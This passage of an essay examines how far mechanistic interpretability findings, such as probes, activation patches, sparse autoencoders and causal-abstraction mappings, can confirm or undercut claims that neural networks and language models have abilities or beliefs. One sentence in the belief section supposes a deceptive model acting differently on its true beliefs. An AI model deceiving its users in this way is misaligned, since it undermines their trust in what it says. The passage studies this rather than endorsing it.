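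The argument also allows a lot of partial lookup. A model needs only 10,000 stored answers to cover a benchmark with 10,000 questions. At 15 bits per token and 16 bits per parameter, Llama 2's training text would take up about 27 times as much space as its parameters, so the model can't contain the whole text word for word. However, a hundredth of the parameters could hold about 750 million tokens, or 7,500 books of 100,000 tokens each. Real networks don't store text this neatly, but the estimate shows that size alone does not prevent a model from memorizing every well-known exam question.

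### What networks do look up

Neural networks are good at memorizing. Millière and Buckner cite a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned the labels of millions of randomly labeled examples. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could only memorize them. Language models also reproduce some of their training text. Lawsuits against OpenAI, notably one from the *New York Times*, document cases in which its models repeated long passages of copyrighted text word for word.

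A slightly more flexible kind of lookup uses n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A model that has counted what tends to follow "The best pet is a" can continue the phrase with "dog" without representing anything about dogs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites several studies that found that language models detect n-grams and learn their statistics.

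An experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly separated memorized material from the rest of a model. The researchers measured how much the loss, averaged over many inputs, rises when a weight changes slightly. Damaging a mechanism that is useful for many inputs raises this average a lot, while damaging a weight that matters only for one memorized passage barely changes it. Removing the components that barely affected the average suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt. The experiment suggests that the model relies on stored entries much more for some tasks than for others.

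Facts may be the clearest case of lookup. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind could not explain how some 50,000 neurons in Pythia 2.8B supply the sport played by each of 1,500 athletes, and later argued that it should have expected to fail. In what it calls a pure memorization task, known examples don't help with new ones. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

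The team explains why such a task is hard to analyze by distinguishing microfeatures, which apply to one or a few examples ("is LeBron James"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("is called George"). Researchers usually understand a circuit by finding macrofeatures in its intermediate steps, such as edges in an image classifier. In a pure memorization task, no available macrofeature helps with the answer, so there are no such intermediate steps to find.

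We can still describe each neuron exactly by listing how strongly it responds to each name. For example, a neuron might respond with 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge. The network's output is then a sum of many such tables. But on a finite set of inputs, this description fits every network, including one that has learned a general rule, so calling a network "just a lookup table" in this sense is uninformative. It would be informative to show that no shorter description exists, but this is hard to prove because researchers may have missed one. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that whenever it ruled out one hypothesis about the neurons, many similar ones remained.

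Few tasks require only memorization. To form English plurals, for example, one can add "s" and memorize exceptions such as "children". The Google DeepMind team calls this "memorization with rules of thumb". Even athletes' names gave Pythia some information about their sport, since a probe given only the last token of a name could predict the sport better than chance.

### Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy

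Beckmann and Queloz, who also worked on the taxi network, reject the idea that language models are approximations of Blockhead. They arrange the mechanisms found in these models in a hierarchy. The lower ones involve no understanding, while the upper ones correspond to three kinds of understanding:

| Mechanism | What the network has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text | an exact sequence of words | reciting a newspaper article |
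| N-gram statistics | what tends to follow a short sequence | "dog" after "The best pet is a" |
| Shallow heuristics | a cue that often goes with the answer | preferring the statement that contains "not" |
| Conceptual understanding | a feature that unites different descriptions of one thing | the Golden Gate Bridge, in many wordings |
| State-of-the-world understanding | how things are connected in fact, or how they currently stand | Michael Jordan's sport; the discs on an Othello board |
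| Principled understanding | a procedure that covers a whole class of cases | modular addition |

The hierarchy is based on the idea, common among philosophers who study understanding, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. A concept connects the different appearances of one thing, a fact connects concepts, and a principle connects facts. The lower mechanisms in the table don't make these connections. For example, an n-gram table has separate, unlinked entries for "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and "California's most famous bridge".

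For conceptual understanding, their main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge in different wordings and languages, and to pictures of it, and its strongest activations came only from that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes about, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, since no normal input activates it so strongly. Still, a table of strings has no single feature that responds to so many descriptions.

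State-of-the-world understanding can be static, like recalling that Marie Curie was a physicist, or dynamic, like Othello-GPT working out a new board as the game goes on. Beckmann and Queloz seem to disagree with the Google DeepMind team about the static kind, since they count it as understanding and the team describes the process as lookup.

A language model can look up facts without looking up whole replies. Blockhead uses the entire conversation so far to find its reply, so a change of wording leads it to a different entry. A language model that has recognized Marie Curie can use the same stored association in any sentence about her, and attention can then pick out the property relevant to that sentence. This ability can be limited, as in the reversal curse, where a model that can retrieve a description from a name may fail to retrieve the name from the description.

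The simplest mechanism Beckmann and Queloz discuss under principled understanding is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. An attention head in an early layer marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer searches for a token with this mark, finds "Jordan" and raises its logit. This works equally well for a repeated sequence of random tokens that never appeared in training. An induction head is also a lookup mechanism, but it searches the current text rather than anything stored in training. Beckmann and Queloz say it falls short of principled understanding because it connects no facts.

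Their main example of principled understanding is the network that first memorized sums modulo 113 and then learned a general procedure. They claim that its circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. The network gets every sum right, including those it never trained on, which a table of its training sums could not do. But their claim seems generous, because we would expect a person who understood the principle to be able to apply it to other moduli and to subtraction, and the network can't.

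Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding crystallized, because it no longer changes after training, and contrast it with the fluid ability to find a new rule on the spot. They cite ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that each require inferring a new rule from a few examples, as evidence that language models are weaker at this fluid ability. That evidence is out of date, because later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far higher on the first version of the benchmark.

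A single model can use all of these mechanisms at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path raises the scores of sports in general because of words like "plays" and "sport", and another raises the score of "basketball" because of the name. Other researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of simple arguments, but other parts of the model can outweigh its result. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. So finding a circuit for a general procedure doesn't show that the procedure determines the answer in every case.

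### When lookup counts against an ability

Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that researchers try to refute. They compare this to animal psychology, where researchers first try to explain behavior by reflexes or simple conditioning. They argue that language models are not Blockheads because they can flexibly combine patterns from their training data to produce new text, although they can also repeat that data. But the hypothesis is too easy to refute when applied to a whole model, which has far too few parameters to store a reply to every possible conversation. Even ELIZA was not a Blockhead, since it used rules to build its replies. Testing the hypothesis on one task at a time is more useful, for example by checking whether a model solves a certain kind of programming problem by retrieving solutions it has seen.

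For some tasks, finding that a network uses lookup would not count against its ability. Someone who knows which sport an athlete plays has usually just memorized it, and no better method exists. The same goes for the plural of "child". Lookup counts against a claim only if the claim implies more than the stored entries can provide, as "can multiply" does. Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which contains the right answer to every problem it covers but has no entry for 13 × 12.

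One could also treat lookup as reducing intelligence by degree. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that, for a table with m entries of b bits each, equals

log₂ m / (m · b)

A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores about 0.001, and one with a million entries scores about 0.000002, so a full Blockhead would score practically zero. This matches Block's verdict without setting a cutoff. But a table with two one-bit entries scores 0.5, far more than a table that can answer a million questions, because the score measures how efficiently a system produces its answers, not how much it can do.

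Treating memorization as a matter of degree is more useful for the mixed systems that researchers actually find. A model may solve some problems of a given kind from memory and others by a general method, and researchers can ask how much of its success depends on each. The balance may differ between two questions on the same test. Merullo's experiment is a step toward measuring it.

In practice, the clearest evidence against a claim about a network's ability is that the network relies on lookup and also fails on new cases. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's training data probably contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that it did much worse on problems that weren't in the data. The contamination alone only makes the original score less reliable evidence of its ability. The worse performance on the other problems is evidence that GPT-4 couldn't solve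 contest problems as well as its score suggested. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone can recognize a false belief, but it did much worse after small changes to the stories. Memorization is a plausible explanation, but the failures are evidence against a general ability to recognize false beliefs whether or not GPT-3 had memorized the stories.

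Blockhead never meets a new case, because its table covers every conversation it could have. If it lacks intelligence, that must be because of how it works. A trained network could memorize every case only in a very small domain. In addition modulo 113, for example, it could memorize all 12,769 sums and never give a wrong answer. It would then be as reliable as a network that had learned a method for adding, so whether it could add would depend on whether adding requires a method.

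When a network handles new cases well, finding that it also looks things up is no reason to deny that it has the ability. A child who has memorized the times table up to 12 × 12 can work out 13 × 12 by looking up 10 × 12 and 3 × 12 and adding 120 and 36, which would be harder without the table.

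## How far a claim about a network's insides can be trusted

If the method behind a finding about a network's insides is unsound, the network's test scores mean as much, or as little, as they did before anyone looked inside. Pollock gives a similar example, in which Herbert makes a claim about swans and Simon says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's word takes away our reason to believe Herbert, but if we then learned that Simon was a liar, we would have that reason again.

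Some of these methods give convincing results even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) alludes to a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Because the analysis did not correct for its thousands of comparisons, it appeared to show activity in the fish's brain. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that one popular class of heatmaps did not depend on whether the network had been trained. This problem does not undermine the horse-tag finding, because Lapuschkin's team also removed the tag and pasted it onto a car.

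### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success is due to the probe. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They then made up a control task. Every word in the vocabulary got a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

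| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking them did. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognize.

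Low selectivity means only that we can't tell what the probe has exploited, not that the information is missing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of the activations. This measure penalizes complicated probes, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

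A control also has to test for the particular way a probe could get the right answer without the network having computed it. Random labels can show that a probe is able to memorize. With Othello, though, the probe might compute the board from the moves itself, and random labels can't detect this because they can't be computed from the moves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains control probes on labels shuffled between sequences, and on a parity task they stay at 50% while the real probes reach almost 100%. This shows that the real probes weren't just relying on position in the sequence, but probes that computed parity themselves would produce the same results.

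An untrained network is a better control for whether the probe does the calculation itself, because a probe can calculate from an untrained network's activations too. Li's team used this control for its nonlinear probe, and Jenner's team used it for Leela. Bush's team compared its Sokoban probes with probes that received only the board. The probes that told apart three kinds of illegal Othello move are more open to doubt, since Cao and colleagues did not follow them up by editing the network's activations. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. In the shortest-path taxi network, for example, a probe could usually locate the taxi, but edits along the probe's directions rarely worked.

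### Patches that open an unused path

Interventions are supposed to fill that gap, but they can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change a single direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes the activation h on one input using the activation h′ from another:

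h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The unit h₁ has no connection to the output. The researchers call h₂ dormant because it is connected to the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and we patch from a run on 5, where it is (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the patch spreads the difference in h₁ equally over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output, 2h₂ + h₃, is again 5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores the input in h₁ and h₂, although neither affects the output in a normal run.

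Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, the model has to name the recipient. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for this signal with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. They measured how much of the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

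| What the researchers patched | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

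Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, and patching the whole MLP confirms this. The trained direction works mostly through its disconnected part, like h₁ in the small example. The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect, which leaves a lot of room for such disconnected parts. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

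*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of distributed alignment search, objects to calling this an illusion. It points out that h₃, the direction Makelov's team considers faithful, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. What remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. But this result depends on leaving the remaining piece at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this small network.

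Wu and colleagues also count a patch that changes 4% of the answers as a failure to find anything. Measuring a patch by the share of the lead it removes can exaggerate small effects. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the lead but changes no answers. Makelov's team had argued that several components often share a signal, so three such directions together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do nothing more than produce the one answer it was trained on. In the experiment with names, by contrast, Makelov's team tested on new names and sentences.

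The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the computation. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. A path that carries no signal in normal runs is weak evidence either way about what the network normally does.

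Of the earlier cases, fact editing is the most open to this doubt. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to a patch of this kind in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, which would explain why edits succeed where a fact isn't stored. The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises a related doubt, because the researchers held it at a strength that no ordinary text produces. The edits to Othello-GPT and the taxi network are safer. They changed the residual stream, which Makelov's team recommends for such work because everything that later layers read passes through it. They also used directions from probes or averages, which the researchers had not trained to change the output. The Othello edits also failed in one-layer networks, so they don't succeed automatically.

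### Many circuits for one network

The results of even a sound intervention can fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to examine every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

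The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for parts that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. Both algorithms passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches.

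The number of explanations grew with the network. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behavior.

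These counts probably overstate the problem for research on larger models. A circuit passed if it worked alone, even if the rest of the network could do the job without it. The completeness score that Arora's team used would exclude many such circuits, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out. XOR also has only four cases, so there are few on which rival explanations could differ. But completeness doesn't help to choose between hundreds of readings of the same circuit, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks to show why.

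Williams and colleagues question whether there must be one right explanation. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without having to choose, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on what researchers want to predict or control. This is a good reply when two explanations are at different levels, but it is less helpful here because Méloux's team deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose.

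When researchers credit a network with an ability, the number of rival explanations matters less than whether they disagree about that ability. All 45,500 readings agree that the network computes XOR. The evidence for the Clock algorithm also fitted Pizza, but both explanations agree that the networks can add. Rival explanations matter more in the debate about arithmetic in language models, because whether a model has an algorithm or a heap of rules depends on which description of the same neurons is right. They also matter for the verb circuits, since a perfect score is compatible with matching the verb to either the subject or the first noun. Claims about modular addition are better protected against rival explanations, because Yip's team derived a bound on the error from the parameters, and because Clock and Pizza predict different confidence for particular sums.

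### Mappings that do the network's work

The search that starts from an algorithm belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. Researchers assign each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's activations. They replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm says it should. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, the researchers first re-express the activations h with a reversible function φ that gives the variable its own slot:

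h_patched = φ⁻¹( φ(h), with the variable's slot filled from another input )

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, φ, to match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs lead to different activations. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough φ can sort them by whatever the algorithm would have computed, and φ does the computation that researchers credit to the network.

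With flexible mappings, a language model can match an algorithm perfectly without being able to do the task the algorithm solves. In experiments, untrained models matched an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task with 100% accuracy, and so did the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

Restricting the mapping φ to linear functions avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix in GPT-J among the evidence that networks don't always do this. They see no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. But they also found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests a partial remedy. Researchers could report the simplest mapping that works for the trained network and compare it with the simplest that works for an untrained one.

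Among the earlier cases, Li's nonlinear probe for the Othello board seemed most likely to have this problem. The linear "mine" and "yours" directions largely resolve it, because a linear probe can compute much less on its own. Beckmann's team used plain averages for the taxi's position and trained no mapping. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a matrix to get their helix, but the fit failed when they scrambled the order of the numbers. Negative results from linear methods, such as the one from Coda-Forno's probe for reversed facts, have the opposite weakness, because these methods can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

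### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Researchers often don't know in advance which features to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of features f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make |x − x̂|² + λ·Σf small. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps all but a few features at zero for each input. Researchers hope these few correspond to recognizable properties of the text.

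Sparse autoencoders can produce different lists of features for the same network, so they don't establish which features it has. When researchers choose a longer list, one broad feature breaks up into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that there is no principled basis for preferring one length to another. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, according to 2025 work cited in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

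That paper's own finding, stated in its title, is more damaging: untrained transformers do as well as trained ones when their features are scored automatically. In this kind of scoring, a language model usually describes what activates a feature, and researchers test how well the description predicts the feature's activity. If this holds, a feature with a convincing description need not reflect anything the network learned. The description may simply fit patterns in the text. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the autoencoders themselves against random baselines.

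A good description of a feature also doesn't establish that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats dividing a network into parts, describing them and validating the descriptions as separate steps. A 2023 study of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that activations can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little or no effect on predictions involving it.

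The findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder only rebuilds one set of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favors transcoders. Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders and trace the computation through this replacement model, but they then have to test the trace on the original model.

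Lindsey's team did this for the last digit of Haiku's sums. The finding that Haiku doesn't carry a 1 is less certain, because a carry could happen in the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and the trace would miss it. The evidence that Haiku has two paths for addition is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has no others.

### What a result needs before it can overturn a behavioral one

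An internal finding can count against a success, as with the horse tag, or against a failure, as with the taxi map. In either case, it should come with the following:

1. The same analysis of an untrained network. A probe also needs a control that would catch the kind of cheating it is capable of.
2. An intervention on the original model, at strengths that occur in normal runs, with random directions for comparison. If researchers trained the direction, they should test it on examples it didn't train on. If one direction has an effect and the whole component has none, they need to explain why.
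3. A limit on how flexible the probe or mapping may be, chosen before the results are in.
4. The strongest rival explanation, with a test on which the two disagree. Researchers can skip this if both explanations support the same verdict about the ability.
5. An estimate of how much of the original behavior the mechanism explains. The tag, for example, accounted for only some of the classifier's successes with horses.
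6. For a claim that something is missing, a demonstration that the method finds it where it exists. Beckmann's team could say that the shortest-path taxi networks lacked a good map because the same measurements had found one in the random-walk network. Removing a component without effect isn't enough, because another may take over.
7. A successful prediction about behavior that nobody had yet tested. DeGrave's team predicted from heatmaps that the side markers on X-rays mattered, then swapped them and watched the diagnosis change. If an internal finding predicts no difference in behavior, even under unusual conditions, whether it can overturn anything depends on what we think an ability is.

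## Whether a mechanism can defeat an attribution of competence

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it knows where the discs are, because they disagree about what knowing is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about language models to deep disagreements of this sort about language and cognition. Philosophers have mostly framed these disputes in terms of belief, which most of them take to be part of knowledge. Abilities such as adding fit this framing less well, because a pocket calculator can add but hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs.

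### Three accounts of belief

An engineer could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, and a programmer could predict them from its program. The computer's opponent predicts them by asking what a player who sees the board and wants to win would do. Daniel Dennett called the opponent's method the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he added that beliefs are as real as any pattern that lets us describe data more briefly than by listing it.

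Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out an unknown language from what its speakers say and when they say it. She can't tell what a sentence means without some idea of what the speaker believes, so she has to start by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this assumption concerns obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves room for many errors about monetary policy. David Lewis allows for more error, since his interpreter should also expect the mistakes she would have made herself with the speaker's evidence and training.

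Dennett, Davidson and Lewis are interpretationists. Interpretationists take a system's desires to be the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs to be whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). On this view, someone who takes an umbrella and wants to stay dry believes it will rain, and what goes on inside a system has no direct bearing on what it believes or desires.

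Dispositionalists say that to believe it is raining is to be disposed to act as if it were. Ruth Barcan Marcus held a view of this kind. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to think and feel, such as being surprised to find the street dry or concluding that the picnic is off. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes it. A dispositionalist can learn a lot about a system's dispositions from its mechanism, just as an engineer can tell from the structure of a pane of glass that it would break if struck. But on this view, if a system has all the right dispositions, no further fact about its mechanism can show that it lacks the belief.

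According to representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief that it is raining is an internal state that represents rain and has the right causal role, such as combining with a desire to stay dry to make someone take an umbrella. Fodor also required that such states affect one another in the ways ordinary reasoning would lead us to expect. On this view, a mechanism can directly defeat a claim about belief, because a system with nothing inside it that represents rain has no belief about rain, however sensibly it behaves. Representationalism is the most developed form of internal realism, and it demands more than Block's psychologism, which only rules out certain mechanisms.

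We can state the disagreement exactly. Let K be the claim that a system knows something, T the results of the tests so far, D everything the system would do in every possible situation, and M its mechanism. All three accounts allow that

P(K | T, M) ≠ P(K | T)

because the mechanism may reveal what the system would do in situations that nobody has tested. Interpretationists, and dispositionalists who count only behavior, add that

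P(K | D, M) = P(K | D)

so the mechanism has nothing to add once all the behavior is known. Representationalists deny this. To say that a mechanism can never matter, even as evidence about behavior, one would have to mean something very thin by K, for instance that the network got these particular sums right. Few people who say that a network can add mean only that.

### What a belief inside a language model would need

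Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many theories of belief don't require anyone to look inside a system. They recommend doing so for language models because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from behavior don't work well on them. Economists, for example, can pay people for honest forecasts. If someone announces a probability x that it will rain, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is p, she expects to earn

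p · [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

which is highest when x = p, so honesty pays best. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

They therefore look for an internal state by which a model marks sentences as true or false, and they propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling it belief-like. The first is accuracy, meaning that where the model should know the answers, what researchers read from the state should mostly be true. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth in any convenient set of examples. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but their examples included sentences like "Penguins can fly" without negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set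 of common facts, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires the state to classify equivalent sentences alike, such as "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna", and to classify a sentence and its negation in opposite ways. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent state must classify one of those claims as true and the other as false. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, would also be roughly coherent.

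Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against it. The direction that separated true from false statements differed between positive and negative sentences about cities.

The last condition, use, most resembles the causal tests in the earlier cases. Suppose researchers change the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model marks the sentence as false. If the model uses this state as a belief, it should stop recommending an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain. Use is hard to test in general because we rarely know a model's goals. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but it will act on them differently.

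Failing some of these conditions is a better reason to deny that a model has a belief than failing others. A system that stored its beliefs about cities and numbers in different ways could still have both, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that they require uniformity partly because it makes the state useful to researchers. Failing the use condition is more serious. The one-layer Othello network had a readable representation of the board that made no difference to its moves, so it would be odd to say, based on that representation, that the network believed anything about the discs.

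Yetman's conditions are less demanding, since they concern representation in general and he stays neutral on belief. A system can also meet them and still fail. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but she still has a map and uses it. Beckmann and Queloz report that both Yetman and the philosopher Iwan Williams require a representation to explain successful performance, but Yetman explicitly rejects tying representation to success. The difference matters for the taxi network, which had a good map but produced many bad routes.

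Some representationalists also require a state to have the right history. On Ruth Millikan's account, a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and it gets that function from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is close enough to natural selection to provide such functions. If Millikan is right, an exact copy of a trained network that came about by accident would represent nothing, and we couldn't discover this from its behavior or its activations.

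Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They think the biggest obstacle to attributing these is that a slight change in a question can change what a model says, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a stable goal. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it.

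They expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because we have "perfect internal access" to language models. But we can read every number in a network without knowing what those numbers represent, as the disputes over probes and patches show. Their claim that language models don't just use shallow heuristics is also too strong for their evidence, which comes from two small transformers, Othello-GPT and the modular-addition network, neither trained on general text.

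### Starting from behavior

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite approach. They start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and then rely on connections between mental capacities: whoever answers a question knows something, and whoever knows something has beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT has understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of ChatGPT as an agent "on par with humans" and criticizes them for leaving some questions unexplored. Grzankowski and colleagues note that most people in this debate argue about one mental capacity at a time, whereas Cappelen and Dever argue for nearly all of them, leaving consciousness aside.

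The argument depends heavily on its first step. Blockhead also seems to answer questions, so anyone who doubts that Blockhead knows things will say that it only produces text that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we should accept the ordinary description until someone gives a reason not to. That is a fair starting point, but the horse classifier was ordinarily described as recognizing horses, and its heatmaps gave a reason to revise that description. Grzankowski argues in a 2024 paper of his own that how a system produces its answers matters for whether it is intelligent, so he recommends studying models from the inside.

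Cappelen and Dever also argue that such study is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. In their argument, as reported by Friedman and Duede (2026) in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a hypothetical "Chomsky module" constrains what the brain does without being part of its neural circuits. Recording neurons would never reveal the module, although we would need it to explain how the brain works. The example is less convincing for artificial networks, since everything that affects a network's output passes through its parameters and activations. Researchers may well fail to recognize how these numbers are organized, but they can examine all of them.

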